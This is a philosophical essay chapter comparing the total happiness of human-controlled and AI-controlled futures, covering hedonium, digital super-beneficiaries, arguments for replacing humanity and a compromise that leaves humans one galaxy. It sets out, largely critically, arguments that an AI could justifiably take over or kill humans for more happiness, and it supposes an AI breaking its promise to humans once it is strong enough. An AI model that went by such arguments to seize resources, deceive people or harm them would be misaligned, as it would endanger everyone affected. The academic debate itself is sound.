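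Another reader of Christiano's essay questioned whether anyone would be optimising at all, and suggested that the future might be full of artificial life with messy, inconsistent preferences and valuable experiences, rather than determined by a single agent. In such a world, nobody would deliberately create happiness or efficiently remove it. Biological life on Earth has similarly produced many pleasant and unpleasant feelings without anyone aiming at them, though it isn't obvious that the pleasures of wild animals outweigh their pains.

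The density argument also implies that suffering would be harder to offset. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Shulman that a civilisation which turned even a modest share of its resources into hedonium might produce enough pleasure to outweigh all the suffering elsewhere in it. Even a slight tendency towards kindness might therefore make the total positive. But an AI indifferent to happiness would create no hedonium, and if it permanently controlled all the resources, it could also prevent anyone else from creating it. Only the pleasures that happened to arise could then offset its workers' suffering.

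Some humans might survive and be happy under such an AI. Greenblatt thinks it reasonably likely that AIs that took over would give a little weight to what living people want, and would not kill everyone. Ten billion contented people on Earth would be a real gain over an AI future without them, but they would be one part in ten trillion of the $10^{23}$ people who, on Bostrom's cautious figures, could live in our supercluster at one time.

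The same reasoning applies if humans are in control. Greenblatt himself said that selfishness and a lack of moral reflection would reduce the value of human and AI futures about equally. If people used the stars mainly to make themselves richer, most of the happiness they produced would be a by-product too.

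## How much happiness humans would produce

A hedonist needs to estimate how much happiness would result if humans stayed in control, as well as if an AI took over. The AI might fill space with machines that feel nothing, but humans might not fill it with happy beings either.

Let 1 stand for the most happiness that anyone could produce from a given stock of resources. Suppose humans devote a share $w$ of those resources to creating happiness on purpose, with efficiency $e$, and the rest yields by-product happiness with efficiency $b$. A human future then reaches this fraction of what is possible:

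$$f = w\,e + (1 - w)\,b$$

People who try to create happiness may not create the most pleasant minds, so $e$ can be well below 1. If their other activities cause more suffering than happiness, $b$ is negative. With $w = 0.05$, $e = 0.5$ and $b = 0.001$, $f$ is about 0.026. If $b$ is −0.03 instead, $f$ is −0.0035, which is worse than an empty universe. Nobody can measure these quantities for the distant future, so the evidence has to come from how people behave now and from arguments about how their behaviour would change.

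### What people do now

Few people try to increase the world's total happiness. Barnett observes that hardly anyone expresses a strong desire to add conscious beings to the universe, apart from wanting to have children. People mostly want happiness, comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, so he expects humans with aligned AIs to spend most of their resources on their own consumption.

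Charitable giving is a rough measure of how much people care about producing happiness. Robert Wiblin, in notes on an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, reports that "effective giving", meaning donations chosen for how much good they do, recently grew by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so these donations are less than 1/50,000 of it. That fraction understates how much people care about happiness, since parents, nurses and friends also work to make others happy, but caring about the people you know doesn't give you a reason to populate other galaxies.

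Some common human preferences would reduce total happiness. Most people want to leave wild habitats alone, while a utilitarian might want to relieve the suffering of the animals there, or use the land for computers that run happy minds. Barnett also thinks that humans prefer small, rich populations to large, poorer ones, and that AIs might care more about reproducing. Shah countered that most people have at least one child, while AIs might not want any.

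The fall in birth rates is a large loss on the total view. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Whether that would have been better overall depends partly on what the extra people would have eaten, because the suffering of farmed animals also counts.

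People already create sentient beings in huge numbers, mostly for food. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now kill over 70 billion land animals a year. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the suffering in animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. A chicken raised for meat lives for around six weeks, so about 8.4 billion are alive at any time, roughly one for every person. Their suffering would cancel out all human happiness only if the average chicken felt about as bad as the average person feels good. Much milder suffering could still cancel out the gains in human happiness over the last few centuries. Laying hens, pigs and farmed fish add to the total, but nobody knows how intense any of this suffering is.

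Farmers breed chickens to sell cheap meat, and the suffering is a by-product, as it would be for an AI that built miserable workers because they were efficient. If meat grown without animals became cheaper, most of this suffering could end even if people cared no more about animals than they do now. But people might treat digital minds just as badly. Forethought points out that many groups won better treatment by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do, and that designers could make digital minds that never complain. Barnett accepts that AIs might be even more callous than humans, but thinks they wouldn't have to behave very well to do better than factory farming.

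### Whether richer people would give more

Humans who controlled the resources of many galaxies would be far richer than anyone alive today. This could make them more generous, because people get less and less from extra spending on themselves, whereas a donor who helps twice as many strangers does twice as much good. Suppose somebody has resources $R$, spends $s$ on herself and gives away the rest, and values the result at

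$$U = \ln s + k\,(R - s)$$

where $k$ measures how much she cares about strangers. Her best choice is $s = 1/k$, however rich she is. If $1/k$ is £1 million, she gives away 9% of a fortune of £1.1 million and 99.9% of a fortune of £1 billion. Even a weak concern for others would eventually determine how she uses almost everything she owns.

Greenblatt finds some support for this in the very rich, who he says devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism. Forethought reads the evidence differently, because billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would yield at a real return of 5%. Both could be right if many billionaires plan to give most of their money later, as some have publicly promised. Still, 6% is far less than the formula predicts for anyone with an ordinary desire for luxury and a real concern for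 strangers.

The formula also assumes that selfish desires fade with wealth, but some may not. Forethought's examples include people who collect galaxies, people who want more and more shrines to their own image, and people who want larger works of art than their rivals have. Someone might also value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. A hedonist should welcome these last two desires, even though they are selfish, because they would produce happiness in proportion to the resources used to satisfy them, while the shrines would produce almost none.

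### Testing Shah's toy model

In Shah's toy model, humans hold a thousand of a million possible sets of values, so utilitarianism gets a weight of 1/1,000 under human control but only 1/1,000,000 in expectation under AI control. The weakest assumption is that AIs would draw their values at random. They learn from human writing, so they might copy human values instead. Let $\rho$ be the probability that AIs inherit the thousand human sets of values, and $1 - \rho$ the probability that they draw afresh. The expected weight of utilitarianism under AI control is then

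$$\frac{\rho}{1{,}000} + \frac{1 - \rho}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

With $\rho$ at zero, human control is a thousand times better. At 1% it is about 91 times better, at 10% about ten times, and at 50% about twice as good. The advantage is roughly $1/\rho$ unless $\rho$ is tiny, so the figure of a million hardly matters once there is a reasonable chance that AIs inherit human values. Shah said that he meant the model only to show why fresh values look bad when everything else is equal, and that how much to worry depends on how closely they correlate with the old ones.

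Shah also gave every set of values the same weight. Real people hold different amounts of power, and the money that goes to effective giving is much less than 1/1,000 of the world's resources. That would shrink the human advantage if AIs drew their values afresh, but not if they inherited human values in the same proportions, because utilitarians would then be equally rare among humans and AIs.

The model also assigns no value to a world run by people who aren't hedonists but care about happiness along with friendship and knowledge, though such a world would contain a lot of happiness. Shah thinks that broadly utilitarian values are not very fragile, and he expects they would survive even if humans genetically engineered themselves or moved onto computers. Barnett argued that if utilitarian values are robust, they could also survive a transfer of power to AIs, and if they are fragile, future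 humans will probably lose them too.

### Generational replacement

Barnett argued for the second half of the dilemma by comparing AIs to our descendants. Utilitarianism had almost no cultural influence 500 or 1,000 years ago, so someone who fears that AIs will abandon it should perhaps fear that our great-grandchildren will too.

Shah agreed that it would be bad if later generations held, for example, that glory comes only from war and that everyone has a duty to enslave their enemies. But he expected his values to correlate better with those of future humans than with those of unaligned AIs, because he shares much more background with future humans. This doesn't require values to be innate, since they might suit many different human cultures and still not suit a culture of AIs.

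Over long periods, even slow change could remove this advantage. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its concern for happiness, and a society that loses the concern never recovers it. The chance that the concern survives 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. After 1,000 generations it is about 0.004%, and after a billion years, or around 40 million generations, it is practically zero.

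The result is very different if people can rediscover the concern. Let $p$ be the chance per generation that a society loses it and $r$ the chance that a society without it gains it. In the long run, societies have it for a fraction

$$\frac{r}{r + p}$$

of the time. If both chances are 1%, that is half the time. If $r$ is only 0.1%, it is 9%. Shah's appeal to background is therefore best read as a claim about $r$. Each new human feels pleasure and pain and usually grows up caring about somebody else who does. Bentham's theory was new in the eighteenth century, but Buddhists had taught compassion for all sentient beings for more than two thousand years, which suggests that humans come to care about feelings again and again.

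Barnett doubted that empathy explains much of this. He said that, anecdotally, explicit utilitarianism seems more common among autistic people, who are often said to share others' emotions less. Shah answered that nearly all humans have some empathy, so comparing more empathetic people with less empathetic ones reveals little about minds that might have no empathy.

Shah's answer works only while our successors remain recognisably human. Forethought expects that some people will enhance their bodies, while others will upload themselves and take on many different forms. A person who edited out the capacity for pain or sympathy would lose part of the background Shah relies on. One participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* concluded that future humans would differ so much from us that we should expect their future to be neutral in value.

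Human values might also stop changing. Shah thinks that advanced AI will soon let people set their values deliberately instead of leaving them to culture. If so, much depends on who sets them and when. A generation that fixed its values today would keep its current attitude to chickens as well as its concern for people.

### Whether thoughtful people would converge

Present behaviour matters less if people will change their minds for the better. Greenblatt expects human preferences to change far more over the next ten million years than they did over the last two thousand. He thinks morally thoughtful people who reflect for long enough will largely converge on broadly utilitarian views like his own. He expects less agreement with AIs, because current training methods seem likely to give them complicated and specific values that leave out things people care about. Barnett calls it wishful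 thinking to suppose that moral arguments strongly motivate humans, or that humans would settle on something like ideal values.

Forethought mostly sides with Barnett on this, though it considers the question for any moral view that might be correct. People with different outlooks now agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any goal. A future society could go beyond them and design lives for one particular purpose, and people who agree now might then disagree widely about which lives are good. For example, the life with the most pleasure might be unvarying bliss with few desires, which a preference utilitarian would consider almost worthless.

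People may also choose not to act on what they would conclude after long reflection. Even if you suspected that after countless years of thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers the same way.

Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which future is best. They would have to agree on which experiences feel best, including kinds that no human has ever had, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought thinks such agreement is especially unlikely if there are no objective moral truths to guide them. For a hedonist, part of the disagreement is factual, because an experience's pleasantness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. But nobody has a way to measure pleasantness,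 so people could go on disagreeing for a very long time.

MacAskill's own views are weak evidence against convergence on hedonism. He has spent much of his career on utilitarian ideas, but in Wiblin's account he now thinks that variety is good in itself and that copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, so he would not fill the universe with copies of the single best life. A hedonist would value every copy equally, because the millionth feels as good as the first. People like MacAskill would create a great deal of happiness but give up some of it for variety, which lowers $e$.

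Greenblatt's position requires that humans who reflect converge on a view that AIs would not reach. Forethought considers this less plausible than either of two alternatives. The first is that hardly anyone converges, human or not. The second is that something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, draws humans, aliens and AIs towards the same view. In the first case, human reflection does not help a utilitarian much. In the second, AIs might also reach that view through reflection.

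That is a serious challenge to Greenblatt, but Forethought was asking whether humans would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value possible. Favoring human control over AI control requires much less agreement. If reflection led half of humanity to care somewhat more about how other beings feel, and had no such effect on AIs, human control would be better for total happiness even if the two halves of humanity never agreed.

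### Trade between people with different values

A minority who care about happiness could have a disproportionately large effect if other people want different things. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because most collectors would rather have the money.

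Happiness might be cheap in the same way. Greenblatt supposes that 10% of people, weighted by their resources, think hard about morality and want to do good on the largest scale, while the other 90% compete for status. The 90% might bid for land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, neither of which takes up much of the universe's computing power. The 10% could then buy most of that power at a low price and run happy minds on it, so $w$ would be far above 10%.

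In Forethought's most favourable case, the majority turns the Milky Way into a conventional utopia and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. There are about 20 billion of these, so the utilitarians would give up only about one part in 20 billion of what they wanted.

This trade works only if most people reach a point where they want no more galaxies. If other people also want as many as possible, for their shrines or for a rival moral ideal, they will want a lot in return for giving any up. Forethought guesses that if one person in $N$ is an altruist, altruists will make up about ten in $N$ of the people whose desires keep growing with their resources. So if one person in 1,000 wanted to maximise happiness, these people might end up with around 1% of the universe instead of 0.1%. That gain is useful but far smaller than the one from the 20-billion-galaxy trade.

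Rivals with unlimited desires could sometimes share the same resources. For example, people who want bliss and people who want wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. This would be a good deal for a hedonist if making the beings wise took little extra computing power, but a poor one if a wise and happy mind needed a hundred times as much as a merely happy one.

Threats could make bargaining worse than no bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. If he pays, he has less to spend on happiness, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. The people who care most about suffering are the easiest to exploit this way and may be the least willing to make threats in return. A majority could also forbid what a minority values most, and hedonium would be an obvious candidate. Moorhouse and MacAskill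 mention that future societies might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs.

Trade requires at least two parties with something to offer. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that moral trade matters only if some people hold the correct views and have significant power, and that these conditions seem very particular. They may not need much power, since Forethought has in mind minorities as small as about one person in a million. But if a handful of people seized control, perhaps none of them would care about happiness beyond their own circle. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* accepts that an AI that took over might have values so alien that it did nothing worthwhile, and that this is less likely with a human. But seizing power is also evidence that a person has a bad character.

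### The estimates in "Better Futures"

In "Better Futures", a 2025 Forethought essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia* and *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and his co-authors argue that a future can avoid disaster and still miss most of the value it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and they think few futures would qualify unless people deliberately aimed at the best outcomes.

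Their reasoning begins with a simple model in which a future's value is a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.03$$

Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. A future can do well on four factors and still score near zero because of the fifth. For a hedonist, the factors might include how many galaxies people settle, how much of their resources supports minds, and how happy those minds are. If people settled half the available galaxies, used a tenth of the resources there for minds, and produced a hundredth of the possible happiness per unit of those resources, they would produce 1/2,000 of the total happiness possible.

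The model is only an illustration, and its result depends heavily on the number of factors. With 66 factors, the average would be about $10^{-20}$. The critic who discussed moral trade makes a more damaging objection for a hedonist. The model multiplies positive numbers, so its result can never be negative, but humans could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale. Moorhouse replied in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely, and left them out to keep the argument focused. Omitting them is reasonable in an essay about improving good futures, but an estimate of how much happiness humans would produce has to include them.

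In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise this to nearly 10%, and after examining them further he settled on 5–10%. If that is about right, some 90–95% of the possible value would be lost even without a catastrophe such as an asteroid strike or a takeover.

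A hedonist can't use this figure directly for $f$. MacAskill is unsure which moral view is correct, so his estimate also covers views on which a good future is easier to reach. The total view is among the hardest to satisfy, because it counts every unused galaxy and every inefficient mind as a loss. His figure also covers futures in which morally valuable AIs replace humans, as well as those under human control, because Moorhouse and MacAskill count humanity as extinct only if it leaves no morally valuable successor.

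A world with only a small percentage of the possible happiness can still be excellent. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. That is about one trillionth of the population that Bostrom conservatively estimates our supercluster could support. Moorhouse warned in the discussion that such fractions can make a future sound barren even if it would be far better than anything humans have achieved.

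Another participant, who leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism, asked why anyone should aim at the best possible future if we will probably miss it. He would rather improve institutions so that society keeps getting better, even if it never reaches the best. Moorhouse hoped that the two approaches would mostly recommend the same things, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. For a hedonist, they could still recommend different things. A society that made its hundred billion citizens steadily happier might never decide to create anyone else, and on the total view it would then miss out on nearly all of the possible happiness.

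## What follows if an AI does produce more happiness than humans

A human society that stopped at a hundred billion happy citizens would leave nearly all the possible happiness unproduced, and an AI might produce it. An earlier chapter gave reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would aim at happiness. But suppose this one does, and the beings it creates really are happy.

If an AI would produce more happiness than humans, a hedonistic utilitarian prefers the AI future. She gives humans no extra weight for being human, including when they produce less happiness. If the AI could produce more happiness with the land and energy that keep people alive, her theory implies that she should let the AI have them.

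### Hedonium

Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in a 2012 essay, according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*. He also named its opposite, dolorium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pain instead of the most pleasure.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make hedonium. It would turn matter into extremely efficient computers and run blissful minds on them. To free energy for more pleasure, it would remove whatever those minds did not need in order to feel pleasure, which might include memory, perception, planning and language. It might save more energy by simulating brains coarsely instead of neuron by neuron, storing and reusing the results of common computations, and letting many minds share most of their machinery.

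These savings are risky because the AI would judge them by its own definition of pleasure. If pleasure turned out to require some memory, an AI that deleted memory would fill the galaxies with machinery that felt no pleasure. Sharing machinery also makes it hard to count minds. If a thousand minds share 99% of their computation, it is unclear whether they feel a thousand pleasures or little more than one. A hedonist needs to know, because her theory adds up the happiness of separate beings.

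### Digital minds and the utility monster

Minds much more like ours could also get more happiness than humans do from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and list nine ways to create them. Most of the nine would increase happiness, but some matter only to people who value satisfied preferences or goods such as friendship.

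The simplest way digital minds could produce more happiness than humans is by using less energy to live. In one example, the energy that sustains a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If each mind were also ten times as happy as the human, the same energy would yield 1,200 times as much happiness. People could also copy digital minds as quickly as they could build the hardware to run them.

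Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that digital minds could be much happier than humans. A few moments in a fire can destroy all of an animal's chances to reproduce, but no single meal or act of mating can improve them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. It also limits our pleasures through boredom and satiety. An engineer could leave out those limits, and might be able to design pleasures as intense as the worst human agony.

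Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we should then measure their lives in the time they experience, not in calendar time. However, speed may add little to total happiness, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster needs roughly a thousand times the computing power, which could instead run a thousand slower minds.

The best size for a mind depends on how happiness grows with cost. Suppose a mind that costs $c$ has a happiness of $c^a$. A budget $R$ pays for $R/c$ such minds, so the total is

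$$\frac{R}{c}\, c^a = R\, c^{a-1}$$

The AI should build the smallest minds that can feel anything if $a$ is less than 1, and one giant mind if $a$ is more than 1. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship between size and happiness were special near our size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

The idea of super-beneficiaries descends from a famous objection to utilitarianism. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it, and complained that utilitarianism seems to require us all to be sacrificed "in the monster's maw". Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, though easy to imagine millions of times as many lives. A large population of happy digital minds could therefore have the same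 claim on our resources as Nozick's monster. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should transfer everything to such minds and let humanity die out, unless we are still useful to them.

They add that most other moral views face a milder form of the problem. Suppose a government pays every citizen a basic income and recognises digital minds as citizens. If digital minds multiply quickly, equal payments will soon fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spends the money where it does the most good, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

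### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

Replacement need not involve killing anyone. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that once we can design artificial beings who would live much better lives than ours with fewer resources, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them. Shiller rules out force and suicide. People might raise artificial offspring instead of children, or each generation might have far fewer children than the last. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants for company.

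Shiller assumed that we will be able to give artificial minds every morally important feature of our own, including consciousness, without our illnesses and vices. He added the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist.

Shiller supported this principle by comparing it to one that most people accept, that we should not badly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. For example, we can't excuse heavy pollution by saying that its victims would never have been born under a cleaner policy. But if our choice determines who exists, it makes no particular person worse off. The objection to pollution must therefore be that it leads to worse lives than we could have brought about. Shiller saw no good reason to forbid choosing worse lives on this basis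 without also favouring better ones.

A hedonist who accepts the total view does not need this argument, because she already counts the happiness of everyone who might exist. The argument matters mainly because it could persuade people who aren't hedonists. Shiller considered the objection that struggle and imperfection make our lives better, and replied that we could give artificial beings the most beneficial imperfections, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans already had exactly the right ones. He also responded to people who value humanity for its contribution to diversity, arguing that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and that we could keep a few small human communities. A hedonist would keep them only if they increased total happiness.

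Hedonistic utilitarianism is also more demanding than Shiller's thesis. He allowed for people's right to have children, and his principle applies only when living people would sacrifice comparatively little. A hedonistic utilitarian must accept any sacrifice by them if replacement would add more happiness than it took away.

Shiller allowed that readers might treat his argument as a reductio, rejecting one of its assumptions because they find its conclusion unacceptable. They could deny that we will ever create artificial minds, or that we could know we had. He called this response very reasonable, especially the second version, but warned that a better understanding of minds might undermine it and reopen the moral question.

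### Killing everyone for slightly more happiness

The objection is stronger when replacement involves killing. Critics have long complained that negative utilitarianism, the view that we should aim only to minimise suffering, implies that we should kill everyone painlessly if we can. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that traditional utilitarianism faces an objection at least as strong. He cites Dale Jamieson, who reported in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected the total view partly because it seems to permit painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy people.

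In Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with others, perhaps machines, who will have a greater sum of well-being. In his Suboptimal Paradise case, the people to be killed live in a world without suffering. The gain can be tiny in both cases. If the people in the paradise would otherwise produce another 1,000,000 units of happiness and their replacements would produce 1,000,001, traditional utilitarianism requires the killing.

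Traditional utilitarianism requires killing in some cases where negative utilitarianism forbids it. Suppose the existing population would go on to have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, while its replacements would have 300 and 60. A traditional utilitarian would kill and replace everyone because happiness minus suffering would rise from 80 to 240, but a negative utilitarian would refuse because suffering would rise from 20 to 60.

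Knutsson finds the traditional verdict more objectionable. Killing seems most acceptable when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. Creating extra happiness does not seem to justify it. Knutsson also doubts that any experience is better than neutral. Few people who enjoy their lives will share that doubt, but a reader can reject it and still be troubled by both cases.

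On the total view, as an earlier chapter showed, even a slight gain for the far future outweighs everything that happens to people now alive. Suppose an AI killed eight billion people who each had 40 years left. On Bostrom's cautious figures, fully settling a supercluster one second sooner would add 10,000 times as much happiness as the killing destroyed, if the inhabitants were as happy on average as the people killed. Anyone sure that such killing would be wrong must conclude that hedonistic utilitarianism is false.

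### Pleasure without happy lives

An AI that maximised pleasure might not create anything like human lives, with friends, plans and memories, which is what many people picture when they like the idea of a universe full of happiness. As far as we know, only living creatures feel pleasure at present, so we can usually increase it only by improving lives or creating new ones. An AI that could make hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, could increase pleasure without doing either.

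Suppose a woman reads in a letter that her daughter has recovered from a serious illness, and feels ten seconds of intense relief. An AI could simulate those ten seconds over and over for a billion years, without simulating the daughter or the rest of the woman's life. If nothing else yielded more pleasure for the same energy, a utilitarian who values only happiness should want the AI to fill the universe with copies of those ten seconds.

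Friendship might also be a poor use of computing power. If a thousand people all know one another, each needs a mental picture of the 999 others. That makes 999,000 pictures that a thousand hermits wouldn't need. The AI would create hermits unless company made people happy enough to justify the extra computing.

A hedonist may reply that the endless ten seconds won't turn out to be the most efficient source of pleasure. Perhaps intense pleasure requires memories and expectations, or perhaps large, complicated minds get more pleasure from the same resources, as they would if $a$ were above 1 in the earlier formula. Either is possible. But if she would reject the endless ten seconds even if they were the most efficient source, she values something besides pleasure.

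The utilitarian could instead say that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life. That would rule out a single pleasant moment repeated over and over, but hedonism does not explain why the rest of the life should matter. She would also have to say how much of a life is enough, and whether the pleasures of animals that make no plans still count. If she keeps hedonism unchanged, she has to accept that the best future may contain no lives that anyone would recognise as happy.

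### Hong's result about other theories

Giving up hedonism may not be enough to justify preserving humanity. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) considers theories on which only well-being has value, whatever well-being consists in. He assumes that consequentialism is true and that AIs can have well-being.

Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten AIs, each with 100 times her well-being. If replacing her with those AIs would improve the world, so would replacing each of the remaining humans, until none were left.

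The first replacement is an improvement on the total view because total well-being rises from 1 to 1,000, and on the average view because average well-being rises from 1 to 100. It is also an improvement under prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for those who are worse off. One version of prioritarianism adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so the human contributes $\sqrt{1} = 1$ and the ten AIs contribute $10 \times \sqrt{100} = 100$. Even under a theory that ignored any well-being above the human maximum, ten beings at that level would be better than one.

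Hong claims in his abstract that "every Welfarist axiology on the market", meaning every existing theory that ranks outcomes only by well-being, would favour giving everything to the AIs. He is more cautious in the body of the paper, where he discusses an exception, the strong person-affecting view. Hong is comparing possible future populations, so on this view the AIs don't benefit from being created and the humans who are never born lose nothing. The view therefore doesn't rank replacement as either better or worse.

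### Group prioritarianism

Hong wants a theory on which it would be worse to replace humanity entirely, so he applies priority to groups instead of individuals. In his group prioritarianism, the value of an outcome is

$$O = g(W_s) + g(W_h)$$

where $W_s$ is the total well-being of the AIs, $W_h$ is that of humans, and $g$ rises more slowly as a group's total grows. Once the AIs have an enormous amount of well-being, a little more for humans can therefore count for more than a lot more for the AIs. One of his motivating examples is a choice between saving the last polar bears and building a shopping mall on their habitat. Many people would save the bears even if the mall would add more to total well-being.

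Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each yields 1 unit of well-being for humans or 1,000 for AIs. Let $g$ be the square root. If the AIs get everything, the value is $\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 316.23. If each group gets half, it is $\sqrt{50{,}000} + \sqrt{50}$, or about 230.68. The best division gives humans 1/1,001 of the resources, just under 0.1%, for a value of about 316.39. If AIs were 10,000 times as efficient, the human share would fall to about 0.01%.

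In this version, excluding humans reduces the value by only about 0.05%, so even a slight advantage to excluding them could outweigh the loss. Hong also considers a logarithm for $g$, which protects humans much better. Each group gets half the resources however efficient the AIs are, and the value falls without limit as human well-being approaches zero. But half the universe would then go to humans, who produce a thousandth as much well-being from it as the AIs, and total well-being would be nearly halved.

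Group prioritarianism also needs a rule for what counts as a group. If each group contributes the square root of its total well-being, one group with 1,000 units contributes about 31.6, while two groups with 500 each contribute about 44.7 together. So it seems that someone could improve the world by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. To avoid this, Hong says that we can't compare populations that contain different groups. But then creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either, and a world of humans alone is neither better nor worse than one that humans share with AIs.

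The theory can also favour the privileged. Hong imagines a handful of extremely well-off royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The larger group may have so much well-being in total that adding one mediocre life to the royal group does more good than doubling the well-being of all its members. Hong acknowledges these drawbacks, and thinks we must give up some of our intuitions to justify human survival.

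A hedonistic utilitarian cannot adopt group prioritarianism without giving up her theory. She counts equal pleasures equally, while Hong's formula weights each pleasure according to how well off the rest of the group is.

### Accepting the conclusion

Some utilitarians accept the replacement of humans. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, who imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö asks why we should not step aside for wiser, more peaceful beings who enjoy life more than we do. Knutsson notes that, to his knowledge, Tännsjö has not defended killing everyone to make way for them, and that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind.

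This reply is consistent and relies only on hedonist premises. A utilitarian can add that our horror at replacement may come from loyalty to our species, and that evolution did not prepare us to judge futures that span galaxies. Shiller similarly urges readers to set aside their attachment to humanity.

However, hedonists rely on intuitive judgments too. Sidgwick asked readers to reflect calmly on what they value apart from happiness, and someone who does so may find a universe filled with the same ten seconds of relief close to worthless. A hedonist needs to explain why that judgment is less reliable than the ones that support her theory.

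### One galaxy for humans

Bostrom prefers a compromise, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Häggström quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). An AI could turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies would still be available for pleasure. If they all had similar resources, the share lost would be at most

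$$\frac{1}{10^{11} + 1} \approx 10^{-11}$$

or about one part in a hundred billion. The actual loss would be slightly smaller, because the people in the Milky Way would produce some happiness as well. With Forethought's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, the share would be about one in 20 billion.

Shulman and Bostrom make a similar proposal, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find this split at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because even 0.01% would make them extremely rich.

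Häggström objects that the fraction is irrelevant, because the decision affects only the Milky Way, where the choice might be between $10^{24}$ thriving beings and $10^{45}$ even happier ones. He argues that a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the compromise, but he doubts that anyone who places great weight on morality could choose it if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. He is right about what hedonism implies, since on that theory a loss matters in proportion to its size, not its share of the total. Bostrom concedes that someone who prefers the compromise is not unconditionally committed to doing what is morally permissible.

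A hedonist could still have a reason of her own to offer the compromise. People who expect an AI to wipe them out will try to stop it, while people who expect to keep a galaxy may cooperate. If the chance of a hedonium future is $p$ without the compromise and $p + \delta$ with it, the offer is worthwhile when

$$(p + \delta)(1 - 10^{-11}) > p$$

which holds if $\delta$ is more than about one part in a hundred billion of $p$. Almost any reduction in conflict would justify giving up the galaxy.

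That reason no longer holds once the AI is powerful enough to ignore human resistance. An AI that cared only about happiness would then produce more of it by breaking its promise, and people who foresaw this would have no reason to trust it. Shulman and Bostrom say the harder problem is making such an arrangement last. They suggest creating a majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it, and point out that societies already protect expensive minorities such as white rhinos and the British Royal Family. A hedonist who wanted people to trust her offer might therefore have to build AIs that would keep the agreement even when breaking it would produce more happiness.

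### Whether killing would go wrong

Utilitarians often say that killing for the greater good is almost never the best act in practice. The killer may be wrong about the benefits, other people will resist, and a society in which people fear such killers is worse for everyone. A hedonist can accept all these reasons because they concern consequences.

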